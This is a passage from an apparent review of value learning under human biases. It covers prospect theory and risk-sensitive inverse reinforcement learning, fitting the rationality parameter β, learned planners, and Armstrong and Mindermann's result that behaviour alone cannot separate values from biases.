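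Loss aversion affects choices only when gains and losses are both possible. A person with the 1992 parameters refuses the earlier coin flip, which pays $200 or costs $100. If $100 is added to every outcome, including the outcome of refusing, the choice is between $100 for certain and an even chance of $300 or nothing. The same person now takes the gamble, because it has a value of 64 and the certain $100 has a value of 58. An extra $100 of wealth would rarely change the choice of someone who maximises expected utility, so the reversal points to loss aversion.

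The learner also has to get the reference point right. Someone who already expected to lose $100 would see the original coin flip as a choice between a certain gain of $100 and an even chance of gaining $300 or nothing, and would accept it. A learner that assumed the reference point was the person's current wealth would wrongly conclude that they were not loss-averse.

Choices between outcomes that are certain avoid these problems, because they provide evidence about the reward weights whatever the person's attitude to risk. A learner could first estimate the weights from these choices, and then estimate the risk parameters from choices with uncertain outcomes.

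Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, prove that well-designed questions can identify a person's costs and risk attitude together. They model risk attitudes with spectral risk measures, which average the possible costs and can give worse outcomes extra weight. They show that any two people with different costs or risk attitudes would disagree on at least one possible choice.

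For example, suppose a car trip can end with no damage, a scratch or a wreck, and a wreck counts as a loss of 1. One person is risk-neutral and counts a scratch as a loss of 0.3. Another judges each option by the average loss in its worst 10% of cases and counts a scratch as a loss of 0.5. Given a choice between a 20% chance of a scratch and an 8% chance of a wreck, both prefer to risk the scratch. The risk-neutral person compares expected losses of 0.06 and 0.08, and the cautious person compares worst-case averages of 0.5 and 0.8. If the chance of a wreck falls to 5.5%, the risk-neutral person prefers to risk the wreck, because 0.055 is less than 0.06. The cautious person still prefers to risk the scratch, because 0.5 is less than 0.55.

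The proof needs at least three outcomes with different costs. With only two, everyone picks the option with the smaller chance of the worse outcome, so a learner can't infer their risk attitudes from their choices. Cheng and colleagues also assume that people choose optimally and that the learner starts with a finite list of candidates that includes the right one. In their simulations, a learner that chose each question to separate the most likely candidates was much faster than one that asked random questions. Spectral risk measures have no reference point, so the proof does not cover loss aversion.

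### Inverse risk-sensitive reinforcement learning

A learner often has to watch what people do instead of asking them questions. *Gradient–Based Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues) develops a method for inferring risk attitudes from sequences of actions. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ratliff and Mazumdar, 2017) extends the method and supplies the proofs.

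They model the person as a risk-sensitive Q-learner, which applies a value function to errors in its expectations, as in Shen and colleagues' stockbroker study. The learner infers that function in four steps:

1. Guess the exponents and multipliers of the value function for gains and losses.
2. Calculate the long-run value Q of every action for an agent with those parameters.
3. Convert these values into action probabilities with the noisy-rationality formula.
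4. Work out how a small change in each parameter would affect the probability of the observed actions, adjust the parameters to raise it, and repeat.

The fourth step is difficult because changing a parameter also changes the value of every later action. Ratliff and Mazumdar prove that these effects satisfy a recursive equation, which the learner can solve iteratively, much as it would the Bellman equation. They also adjust the value function, because with exponents below 1 the usual curve is infinitely steep at the reference point, which makes the calculation unstable. Their version has almost the same shape but a finite slope there.

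They tested the method on simulated agents in a gridworld, where most squares give a reward of 0.1 or −0.1 and a run ends at a square worth 1 or −1. The agents had five styles of behaviour, from risk-seeking to strongly loss-averse. After 1,000 runs by each agent, the learner's policy was close to the agent's, with an average total variation distance between 0.01 and 0.05 (0 means the policies are identical and 1 means they have no actions in common).

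In another test, the agent had a prospect-theory value function, but the learner assumed an exponential one, which cannot be both concave for gains and convex for losses. The distance rose from 0.015 to 0.054, yet the learner still predicted the agent's most likely path. Correctly predicting what someone will usually do is therefore weak evidence that a learner has modelled their attitude to risk correctly.

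The ride-sharing test used real prices and travel times for a 5 a.m. trip in Washington, D.C. A simulated passenger could take a ride at the current price or wait in case the surge charge fell. Waiting carried a penalty, and the passenger eventually had to take the ride. The learner's policy was again close to the passenger's, with distances of around 0.01 between them. More loss-averse passengers were more likely to take the ride straight away.

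These tests cover only part of the joint problem, because the learner knew the rewards and the reference point was always zero. The scores also compare policies rather than parameters. In Ratliff and Mazumdar's setting, doubling the multipliers for both gains and losses leaves every choice unchanged, so a learner can infer only their ratio from the data. The method also cannot separate curvature from probability weighting, as cumulative prospect theory does, because it uses a single function to distort both outcomes and probabilities.

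*Learning prospect theory value function and reference point* (Nar, Ratliff and Sastry, 2017) addresses how to infer the reference point as well from a sequence of decisions. The journal version of *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ratliff and Mazumdar, 2020) still lists estimating the reference point as an open question for its approach.

### Coherent risk and human drivers

Instead of prospect theory, a learner can model risk attitudes with coherent risk measures, a family of formulas from finance. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) extends earlier work by Majumdar and others that used these measures. A coherent risk measure scores an action by its highest expected cost under any probability distribution in a given set. The person is risk-neutral if the set contains only the true distribution,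 and considers only the worst outcome if it contains every distribution.

The learner has to infer both this set and the weights the person gives to different costs. A driver who keeps far behind the car ahead may think it is likely to brake, or may dislike getting too close more than other drivers do. In the equations, each probability appears only multiplied by a cost weight.

For single decisions, Singh and colleagues separate the probabilities from the cost weights by using the fact that each set adds up to one. Suppose a driver acts as if the car ahead has a 60% chance of braking, and gives getting too close a weight of 0.25 and falling behind a weight of 0.75. The products are 0.15 and 0.45 if the car brakes, and 0.10 and 0.30 if it does not. The two products for braking add up to its probability, 0.6, and the two for getting too close add up to its weight, 0.25. This method is exact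 only if the data determine the products exactly. It also becomes impractical for long sequences of decisions, where the learner instead searches for the combination of probabilities and weights that makes the driver's actions most likely.

The researchers tested this second method on ten people in a driving simulator. Each person had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the car ahead had a 30% chance each of doing nothing, accelerating or braking, and a 10% chance of changing lanes. The learner inferred each person's cost weights and risk attitude from one minute of driving, and the researchers tested its predictions on another minute.

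For all ten drivers, the risk-sensitive learner predicted the distance between the cars better than a risk-neutral learner did. The improvement ranged from 3% to 22%, averaged about 11%, and was largest for the most cautious drivers. One driver stayed about six car lengths back and behaved as if the car ahead had a 50% to 85% chance of braking.

For another driver, the two learners reached different conclusions about values. The risk-neutral learner gave falling behind only slightly more weight than getting too close, 0.23 compared with 0.19. The risk-sensitive learner gave falling behind more than eight times as much weight as getting too close, 0.64 compared with 0.07. Its predictions of the distance were 13% more accurate, which is a reason to trust its weights more. But the driver's true weights are unknown, so the experiment cannot show that these were correct.

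The experiment also mixes risk attitudes with beliefs. The drivers had to judge the probability of each manoeuvre from experience, so a driver who acted as if braking were likely may have misjudged how often it happened. An assistant could correct that mistake by telling the driver the true probability, but a dislike of risk would remain.

Coherent risk measures also leave out the reference point. Adding the same amount to every outcome never changes how they rank actions. They therefore cannot explain why Tversky and Kahneman's students answered differently after the experimenters added $70 to every amount.

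### Robots that expect people to avoid risk

A robot that works alongside people can use a model of their risk attitudes to predict what they will do. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) compared noisy rationality with cumulative prospect theory for this purpose. Both models were given the rewards and probabilities, so the studies tested how well they predicted behaviour, not how well they inferred values.

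In the first study, 30 people imagined returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. If they accelerated and the light turned red, they would get a $500 ticket. If they stopped, they would pay a fine for returning the car late. Most people stopped, both when the light had a 95% chance of turning red and when it had a 5% chance, though stopping was the better choice on average only at 95%. When one option was clearly better, people chose it in 93% of trials.

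The prospect-theory model fitted people's choices much better when the chance was 5%, and about equally well when it was 95%. This result was almost guaranteed, because noisy rationality cannot fit a majority that chooses the worse of two options, while prospect theory has enough adjustable parameters to match one. Kwon and colleagues also scored each model on the same choices they had used to fit it, so the comparison doesn't show how well the models would predict new choices.

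In the second study, a person and a robot arm stacked cups into a tower. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable tower earned 105 if it stood, but it fell 80% of the time, so it averaged 21. Among 50 people who answered online, 84% chose the stable tower, and people in the laboratory built it in 75% of trials.

These choices are cautious, but the standard version of prospect theory does not predict them. The 1992 parameters give the 20% chance of success a weight of 0.26, so the unstable tower has a value of 15.7 and the stable one 14.0. The prospect-theory model could fit the choices because Kwon and colleagues estimated new parameters from them.

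Ten people then built a tower with each version of the robot. The noisily rational robot predicted that they would build the unstable tower, so it often reached for a cup they wanted. With the prospect-theory robot, people finished sooner and the robot's arm travelled a shorter distance. Both differences were statistically significant, but people only marginally preferred working with that robot. A simpler robot that predicted people would choose the safe option might have done just as well, since the benefit came from predicting the stable tower.

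The third study is better evidence for prospect theory, because Kwon and colleagues fitted each model to a person's choices in one maze and tested it on another. Seventeen people collected points along routes through the mazes without knowing which of two sets of rewards applied, one with a probability of 95% and the other 5%. In the test maze, 12 of the 17 gave up a certain 2 points for a 5% chance of 25, which is worth 1.25 on average. Fifteen also gave up about 0.2 points on average to avoid a 5% chance of losing 8.4. The 1992 parameters predict both choices. Overall, the prospect-theory model explained people's routes through the test maze significantly better than noisy rationality.

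### Learning rewards from risk-sensitive preferences

Tung and colleagues tested joint estimation in simulation. Their robot travels through corridors, doorways and open spaces, and chooses among seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left. Because pedestrians react unpredictably, the researchers simulate each action 50 times in each scene to find the range of possible outcomes. Five features describe an outcome: the robot's distance from pedestrians, how far it makes them change course, its progress, the smoothness of its path and the number of collisions.

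Simulated users with the same reward weights but different attitudes to risk compared pairs of actions. One user maximised expected utility, and another followed prospect theory with parameters that Tversky and Kahneman had reported. A third was more sensitive to risk, with a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of 3, value-function exponents of 0.80 and probability-weighting parameters of 0.50. One learner assumed that users maximised expected utility, while the other estimated the prospect-theory parameters along with the reward weights.

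Each learner had lower regret when its assumption matched the user. When the user followed prospect theory, the prospect-theory learner's regret fell steadily as it saw more comparisons, but the expected-utility learner's regret stayed high because it lacked the parameters to represent that user's choices. When the user maximised expected utility, the prospect-theory learner did worse because it had unnecessary parameters to estimate. More data should reduce this disadvantage, because prospect theory becomes expected utility when λ, the exponents and the weighting parameters all equal 1 and the reference point is zero.

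The results do not directly show which learner found the right reward weights. Tung and colleagues measured regret as the difference in value between the action the true user model would choose and the one the learned model chose. If that value includes the user's attitude to risk, a learner with perfect reward weights could still have high regret because it weighed risks differently from the user. The regret scores would then partly measure how well the learner copied the user's attitude to risk.

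The simulation also represents rare accidents crudely. With 50 runs per action, the smallest nonzero probability it can estimate is 2%, and an accident with a 1% chance would be missing from about 60% of sets of 50 runs. Estimating probability weighting for rarer collisions would take many more runs.

Finally, the users were synthetic, and those who followed prospect theory did so exactly, apart from random errors. The prospect-theory learner therefore started with a model of the right form. Tung and colleagues call their results preliminary and leave tests with people to future work.

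## The view that a simple or a learned model of the human is enough

Fitting prospect theory to a person takes a lot of data, and the effort is wasted if something else explains the person's choices. Some researchers therefore doubt that designers should write particular biases into a value learner. One alternative is to keep the assumption that people are noisily rational and adjust how much noise the learner expects. Another is to train a neural network on examples of how people plan, so that designers don't have to specify the bias.

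### The case against naming the bias

People have too many biases to model one by one. The larger dataset in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* covers 29 biases, and a person can show several at once. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) write in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* that people probably use different shortcuts in different tasks. A model of how someone bets may therefore do poorly at predicting how they drive.

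Assuming the wrong bias can also mislead the learner. Shah and colleagues imagine a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, a common error called the planning fallacy. A learner that assumes the bias is hyperbolic discounting might instead infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and could then delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

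Prospect theory carries the same risk. A learner that mistakes someone's fear of financial ruin for loss aversion might accept bets that the person can't afford to lose. Tung and colleagues found that the extra parameters are also a disadvantage when the person maximises expected utility.

Noisy rationality has only one parameter, β, and its effect is easy to understand. A lower β makes the learner give each choice less weight. Researchers can also try to make people fit the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) taught people a reward function and then tested ways to bring their answers closer to a chosen model, such as training them to follow it or changing the question.

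A more realistic model of the human isn't always more useful. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, used rule-based and learned models of the human to train simulated robots to drive on a highway and to receive objects from people. The models that resembled human behaviour more closely did not consistently produce better robots. But these robots only needed partners to practise with, and did not have to infer what anyone valued.

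### Fitting the rationality parameter

Many value learners set β to 1 or another fixed number for every kind of feedback. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, argue for estimating β from data. Steering a robot is harder than choosing between two finished attempts, so the same person may make many mistakes when demonstrating a task and few when comparing attempts.

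Their method starts with a calibration phase:

1. The researchers give the person a known reward function, such as a number of points for each colour of square on a grid.
2. The person demonstrates routes, compares routes or stops the robot, according to those points.
3. The learner finds the β that makes this feedback most likely.
4. The learner then uses that β to infer reward functions it does not know.

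Suppose one option is worth 1 point more than another, and the person picks it 62 times out of 100. The best-fitting β is then ln(62/38), or about 0.49.

Setting β too high is dangerous because the learner gives too much weight to the person's mistakes. Suppose a person picks the worse of two options whose rewards differ by 1, and the learner is comparing the true reward function with a rival that swaps the two rewards. The mistake multiplies the odds in favour of the rival by e^β, which is 2.7 at β = 1 and 148 at β = 5.

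In simulations, overestimating β led to much higher regret. Underestimating it had little effect on the resulting behaviour, although it made the estimated reward values less accurate. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise choosing a low β when in doubt.

The fitted β also helps the learner decide which kind of feedback to ask for. Comparisons were more informative when the simulated person was close to random, and demonstrations when the person was close to rational. A bias may affect only one kind of feedback. Someone who misjudges the chance of slipping will plan poor routes, but can still say which of two completed routes is better.

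A study with seven people supported the method. Fitting β improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations, which people gave using deliberately slippery controls. It made no real difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the learner could choose between the two kinds of feedback.

Other researchers fit a separate rationality parameter, β, to each annotator. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes this as a common way to model differences between people.

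### Where a single parameter falls short

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with three of the biases from *Human irrationality*: short-sightedness, optimism and the extremal bias, which overweights the best moment. They compared a learner with β = 1, one with a fitted β and one given the true bias. When the learners used demonstrations, fitting β reduced regret for short-sightedness and the extremal bias but not for optimism. The learner given the true bias often did much better than the one with a fitted β.

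When a simulated person was both short-sighted and extremal, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with the true model. A regret of 0 is the best possible, and 1 is no better than acting at random. The standard errors were around 0.1, so the difference between 0.11 and 0.05 could be due to chance.

Fitting β failed for optimism partly because the best value varied between reward functions, so a value from calibration did not carry over. Very optimistic behaviour also did not resemble noisy rationality under any reward function.

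When the human was extremely short-sighted, a model that assumed noisy rationality could match the behaviour closely, but it did so about equally well with every reward function the researchers sampled. A close fit therefore does not show that the learner has found the right values.

None of these tests included loss aversion. Suppose a person always refuses the coin that pays $200 or costs $100, and the calibration phase counts every dollar equally. The best-fitting β for these refusals is zero, so the learner treats them as random and ignores them. This is safer than concluding that the person cares little about money, but a learner with a correct model of loss aversion could learn something from the refusals.

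A single β also doesn't help when most people make the same mistake, as in the Linda problem. Varying β between comparisons works better, but it requires a judge that can recognise each bias, so someone still has to know what the biases are.

A fitted β can also go out of date as people improve with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for learning how people fall short of optimal behaviour assume that people's policies stay the same. Ghosal and colleagues themselves caution against treating all human behaviour as noisily rational, and call for more sophisticated models of bias.

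### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn a person's planner. Armstrong and Mindermann had proved that one cannot infer both the planner and the reward function from behaviour alone, so Shah's team had to add assumptions.

They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This assumption alone is not enough to infer what the person wants, because someone who maximises a reward function behaves exactly like someone who minimises its negative. Their first algorithm therefore also assumes that the learner knows what the person wants in some tasks. The second assumes instead that the person is close to optimal.

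Both algorithms use a value iteration network. Given a map and a reward function, the network calculates how likely the person is to make each move from each square. Its layers approximate repeated use of the Bellman equation, but training can change the calculation, so the network can learn to make the same planning mistakes as a particular person. To predict the person's moves, the learner can adjust either the network or the rewards while keeping the other fixed.

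Algorithm 1 has two steps:

1. Train the network on tasks with known rewards.
2. Keep the network fixed and find the rewards that best explain the person's moves in the other tasks.

Algorithm 2 has three:

1. Train the network to copy a simulated optimal agent.
2. Use it to make a first estimate of the person's rewards.
3. Adjust the network and the rewards together to fit the person's moves.

The optimal starting point is essential. Without it, Algorithm 2 achieved only 2.6% of the possible reward.

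The researchers tested the algorithms on random 14-by-14 gridworlds, each with walls and seven squares that carried a reward or penalty. They simulated an optimal person and five biased ones: a Naive hyperbolic discounter, a Sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, one person who was overconfident that their moves would go as intended, and one who was underconfident. They also simulated a noisy version of each, making 12 in all.

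The learner received 8,000 demonstrations, each a complete policy for one grid. For Algorithm 1, 7,000 of these came with known rewards. The researchers then planned optimally with the inferred rewards and measured how much of the maximum true reward this achieved, averaged over ten runs.

| Learner | All 12 people | Six without noise | Six with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimality | 67.0% | 86.6% | 47.4% |
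| Network, assumes noisy rationality | 79.7% | 74.6% | 84.8% |
| Algorithm 1 | 89.5% | 86.6% | 92.5% |
| Algorithm 2 | 86.4% | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact planner, assumes optimality | 71.9% | 95.8% | 48.1% |

On average, both learned planners did better than either fixed assumption. Much of their advantage was that they could be used without knowing in advance whether the person was noisy. Assuming optimality worked as well as learning the planner when there was no noise, and assuming noisy rationality worked almost as well as Algorithm 2 when there was. Algorithm 1 was clearly better mainly for the noisy hyperbolic discounters, where it scored over 98% and the noisy-rationality assumption scored 77% or less.

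The last row of the table shows how much using a network reduces the reward. For the optimal person, an exact planner reached 98.1% of the possible reward, compared with 86.9% for Algorithm 1. The exact planner also did better for all five people who were biased but not noisy, even though it wrongly assumed that they were optimal. For these people, the network's approximations reduced the reward more than the wrong assumption did.

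The exact planner did very badly with some noisy people, scoring below 9% for two of them. Fitting β is the obvious remedy, but the study did not include an exact planner that assumed noisy rationality. Such a planner might have been the strongest simple alternative to learning.

High scores were also easy to get on this task. Shah and colleagues suspect that a person who eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is, and that a learner can score well just by going there. The scores are therefore weak evidence of whether the learner has correctly inferred how much the person values the other squares.

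The tests did not include loss aversion, and the two algorithms would probably handle it differently. Suppose a person treats every penalty as 2.25 times as bad as it is, but otherwise plans perfectly. They would make the same moves as an optimal planner facing penalties 2.25 times as large. Algorithm 2 starts with an optimal planner, so it could fit the moves perfectly by inferring inflated penalties, with no need to change the planner. Algorithm 1 could detect the bias because the person would overreact to penalties of known size.

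### Whether the planner is still the weak point

Shah and colleagues expected their approach to become more practical as planning networks improved, and the networks have since improved a great deal. *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared the original type of network with a much deeper one. In 35-by-35 mazes where the shortest path took 100 to 200 steps, the original never reached the goal, while the deeper network reached it 99.99% of the time. Even in 15-by-15 mazes, the original failed when the path was longer than 30 steps.

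However, the new network learned by copying optimal paths. The study did not test whether the network could learn a biased person's planner or help infer rewards.

A learner can also infer rewards without a planner. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a network on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards, to predict rewards directly from new behaviour. They reran the gridworld test with the same 12 kinds of people. For every kind, their method came close to the maximum score and matched or beat Algorithm 1. At least on this test, the weak results from 2019 therefore no longer show the limits of learning from data.

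Schwarzer and colleagues also tried their method on a simulated robot arm. In the hardest demonstrations, the arm circled the mirror image of its goal, but the method still correctly inferred where the goal was. On a scale where 0 means no closer to the goal than at the start and 1 means at the goal, an arm trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.93 and one trained on the true rewards scored 0.96. Methods that assumed near-optimal demonstrations scored below zero.

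The method depends on its training data. It scored 0.93 after training on 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each, but only 0.50 with 80 tasks and 100 labelled states each. It also requires people to behave the same way during training and use. If a new demonstrator pointed straight at the goal, a learner trained only on mirrored demonstrations would send the arm to the wrong place.

Suitable data on risk biases would be hard to collect. An experimenter can assign points to the outcomes of a game, but nobody can look up how much a person values avoiding a $1,000 loss. If the training labels count losses at face value, the learner will adopt the labeller's assumption that any extra aversion to losses is a mistake.

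Large models trained on human choices do not fill this gap. Centaur, one such model, predicts choices without separating values from planning. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found that Centaur also struggles to generate human-like behaviour, even in tasks it was trained on. When the rewards in one task switched without warning, some of its simulated participants never adapted.

Other researchers specify the kind of bias and learn its strength from data. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, assume that people look only a limited number of steps ahead, and that this number depends on the situation. They train several planners that share one reward function but look different numbers of steps ahead. A second network then learns how much weight to give each planner in each situation.

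They tested it on real people playing two computer games, and compared it with a standard method that assumes noisy rationality and unlimited foresight. In the road-crossing game, played by 52 people, the new learner correctly predicted 64.7% of actions and the standard method 54.9%. In the highway-overtaking game, played by 47 people, the figures were 71.8% and 62.9%.

The better model of planning improved the predictions, but the rewards it inferred were consistent with those from the standard method. The standard method may already have been accurate enough about what players valued in these games, or both methods may have made the same mistake. It is impossible to determine which from this experiment, because the players' true reward functions are unknown.

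## The view that behaviour alone cannot separate values from biases

Every method of inferring values described so far assumes something about how people choose, such as that they plan near-optimally or have a known kind of bias. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a learner cannot infer values from behaviour without such an assumption. This is true even if the learner knows exactly what a person would do in every situation, so more observation cannot replace the assumption.

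### Any values fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R) of a planner and a reward function, which together determine the person's policy π:

p(R) = π

They assume that the learner already knows the policy π perfectly and only has to split it into a planner p and a reward function R. A pair (p, R) is compatible with π if p and R together produce π.

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that outputs the policy whatever reward function it receives. Such a planner makes a person's behaviour compatible with loving money, hating it or not caring about it.

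The same gap appears in Bayes' rule. To judge how well a reward function explains the behaviour, the learner averages over possible planners:

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) · P(p)

The learner can't calculate this probability without a prior belief P(p) about how people plan. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without further assumptions.

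Three compatible pairs exist for every policy. Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate, because they only repackage the policy:

- The planner ignores rewards and the reward function is zero everywhere. The person wants nothing and follows π anyway.
- The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever π prescribes and 0 for anything else. The person wants to do exactly what they do, so they never make a mistake.
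- The planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function is the negative of the previous one. The person wants to avoid everything they do and always fails.

Another pair is harder to dismiss because it starts from a sensible explanation. Given any compatible pair (p, R), we can reverse the sign of every reward and replace the planner with one that reverses the signs again before it plans. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is the same. If a person seems to pursue a goal competently, their behaviour is therefore also consistent with wanting the opposite and pursuing it in exactly the wrong way.

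### Three explanations of a refused bet

Suppose a person refuses the coin flip that pays $200 or costs $100. To keep the arithmetic simple, ignore probability weighting and the curvature of the value function, and set the loss-aversion factor to 2.25. At least three pairs explain the refusal:

1. The person values every dollar equally, but the planner multiplies losses by 2.25 before choosing.
2. The planner is rational, but the reward function has a kink at zero. A dollar lost on a bet really is 2.25 times as bad as a dollar won is good.
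3. The planner is rational and every dollar counts equally, but the person also suffers on learning of a loss. The pain of losing $100 is as bad as losing another $125.

All three give the flip a value of 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 225 = −12.5, so the person refuses.

Now suppose that an assistant manages the person's money. It can take one flip and show the person the result, or take 100 flips and report only the total. The 100 flips gain $5,000 on average, and the chance of an overall loss is about 1 in 2,300. The best action depends on the explanation:

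| Explanation | One flip, result shown | 100 flips, only the total reported |
|---|---|---|
| Loss-averse planner, linear reward | Accept | Accept |
| Rational planner, kinked reward | Refuse | Refuse |
| Rational planner, pain of losing | Refuse | Accept |

The second explanation rules out the 100 flips because every lost flip counts as −225, whether or not the person hears about it.

An observer could distinguish the second explanation from the third by offering bets whose individual results stay hidden from the person. But no choice can distinguish the first from the second, because any given bet gets the same number under both. Choices also cannot distinguish the third from an explanation in which the planner exaggerates only the losses that the person will hear about.

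*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts this with physics. One could propose that invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could refute this theory without also refuting general relativity, but that does no harm because both theories make the same predictions. Explanations of a person's behaviour can also agree on every prediction, yet a system that tries to satisfy the person's preferences will act differently depending on which explanation it adopts.

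### What caution can guarantee

An assistant that doesn't know the person's reward function might look for a policy that is acceptable under every reward function the person might have. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this can achieve little, because whatever policy the assistant follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible regret. They use a theorem that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for agents with corrupted reward signals.

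The reason is that every reward function has a negative. Suppose a robot can leave a person at one end of a corridor, worth 1, at the other end, worth −1, or in the middle, worth 0. Leaving the person at either end risks a regret of 2, the largest possible, because the values may be the other way round. Stopping in the middle gives a regret of 1 in both cases. The theorem concerns the least favourable reward function, so it does not provide an estimate of an assistant's typical regret.

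Considering several possible reward functions does not solve the problem. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* points out that an assistant that has used all the available evidence will maximise the average of the reward functions that remain. If a reward function and its negative are equally likely, that average is zero for every action, and the assistant has no reason to prefer one action over another.

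### Why preferring simpler explanations does not help

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Their argument has three steps:

1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy.
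2. A short piece of extra code turns the policy into any of the degenerate pairs.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest compatible pair.

Suppose the shortest program for the policy has 1,000,000 bits. If applying a planner to a reward function takes 50 bits, every compatible planner-reward pair takes at least 999,950 bits. If repackaging the policy as a degenerate pair takes 100 bits, that pair takes at most 1,000,100 bits.

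The negated pair is also about as simple as the original, since it differs by only two minus signs. A program that minimises a cost need not be longer than one that maximises a reward.

These results depend on the programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the right pair has a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a reasonable language, in which basic operations such as reversing a sign are short. They also extend the argument to measures that count running time as well as length.

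### What they prove and what they argue

The proofs show that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest and that negating a pair barely changes its complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the pair people would endorse is more complex than the degenerate ones, and they give three informal arguments for this.

First, a full account of someone's biases contains a lot of detail. In the anchoring bias, for example, an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something. A full account would have to explain why, and by how much, the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

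Second, people's judgements about what counts as a mistake vary. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied Allais's problem in 1974, people disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Third, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to derive values from behaviour and have not found one.

The first argument is incomplete, because human behaviour is complex too. If behaviour comes from something like goals and a biased planning process, the endorsed pair might be the shortest way to generate it. The second argument is more relevant, because it suggests that someone has to add information to the policy to identify which actions were mistakes. But people can disagree about explanations that differ in complexity, so their disagreement does not show that we could never use simplicity to choose one.

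Explanations that are "almost as simple" can also differ greatly in probability. Under a standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so 20 extra bits make it about a million times less likely. A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's NeurIPS submission raised the related concern that the number of pairs counted as among the simplest grew exponentially with a constant that the paper did not bound. The reviewer considered the simplicity result the paper's main contribution, since the regret theorem was already known.

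Even if the conjecture is false, the negated pair remains a problem. A learner that found the right explanation through simplicity alone would still need a reason to assume that people usually pursue what they want rather than the opposite.

### Unlimited data and the model of mistakes

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without a theorem. Suppose an AI system has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. Even then, Christiano considers it a wide-open problem to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants.

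The table already gives perfect predictions, so the system could imitate the person. But to do better than the person, it needs to know which parts of the behaviour to keep and which to correct. A model of the person's mistakes supplies that information, which is why Christiano calls this model "the main affair".

Ordinary machine learning cannot produce such a model by aiming for accuracy because, for example, a loss-averse planner with a linear reward predicts every choice as well as a rational planner with a kinked reward. Asking what the human brain is optimised for does not help either. Christiano suspects that the most likely principled answer is reproductive success, which is not what people mean by their values.

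Christiano accepts that simple models of error work in narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people are nearly rational. The difficulty arises in tasks such as designing a city or running a company, where people would want an AI system to make better decisions than human experts.

### Shared assumptions about mistakes

People infer one another's values all the time, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone, and call these normative assumptions. *Normative assumptions*, a post about regret, defines them as assumptions that distinguish between pairs that produce the same policy.

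Economists can infer people's values from their behaviour by assuming that they choose rationally. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark's high tax on new cars, in which Gillingham and colleagues inferred what people valued from the cars they owned and traded. The study found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on fuel could leave most Danes better off. If car buyers had systematically underestimated fuel costs, the same purchases would imply different values, and the conclusion about welfare might change.

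The post on regret tests the assumption that people express regret accurately. In its example, someone receives either a sword or an iPhone, and says they are happy with the sword or unhappy with the iPhone. If the assumption holds, the learner can conclude that the person prefers the sword. But the learner still can't rule out someone who does everything wrong, and who wanted the sword, meant to lie about it and failed.

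Seeing whether the person tries to get the sword would help. The assumption also needs exceptions, since people may hide their disappointment when a relative gives them a present. A learner that allows for every exception again has trouble telling biases from values.

A companion post, also titled *Normative assumptions*, looks at how people decide what counts as a bias. Imagine that a buyer offers more for a product in three situations:

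- after hearing a high but irrelevant number;
- after a compliment from the seller, where an insult would have lowered the offer;
- after the same compliment, when the whole exchange is broadcast to the public.

The post classifies the first case as a bias, the last as perfectly rational and the second as somewhere in between. The buyer behaves the same way in all three, but people judge the random number irrelevant to what the buyer values, the compliment relevant and the public compliment very relevant. On this account, whether people judge behaviour rational depends largely on a theory of what should not matter.

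This approach settles some cases from prospect theory better than others. Many people would agree that describing the same final amounts as gains or losses should not change a choice, and that assumption counts against a reward function that depends on wording. People agree less about whether it is a mistake to dread losing $100, or to give extra weight to certainty as in Allais's problem.

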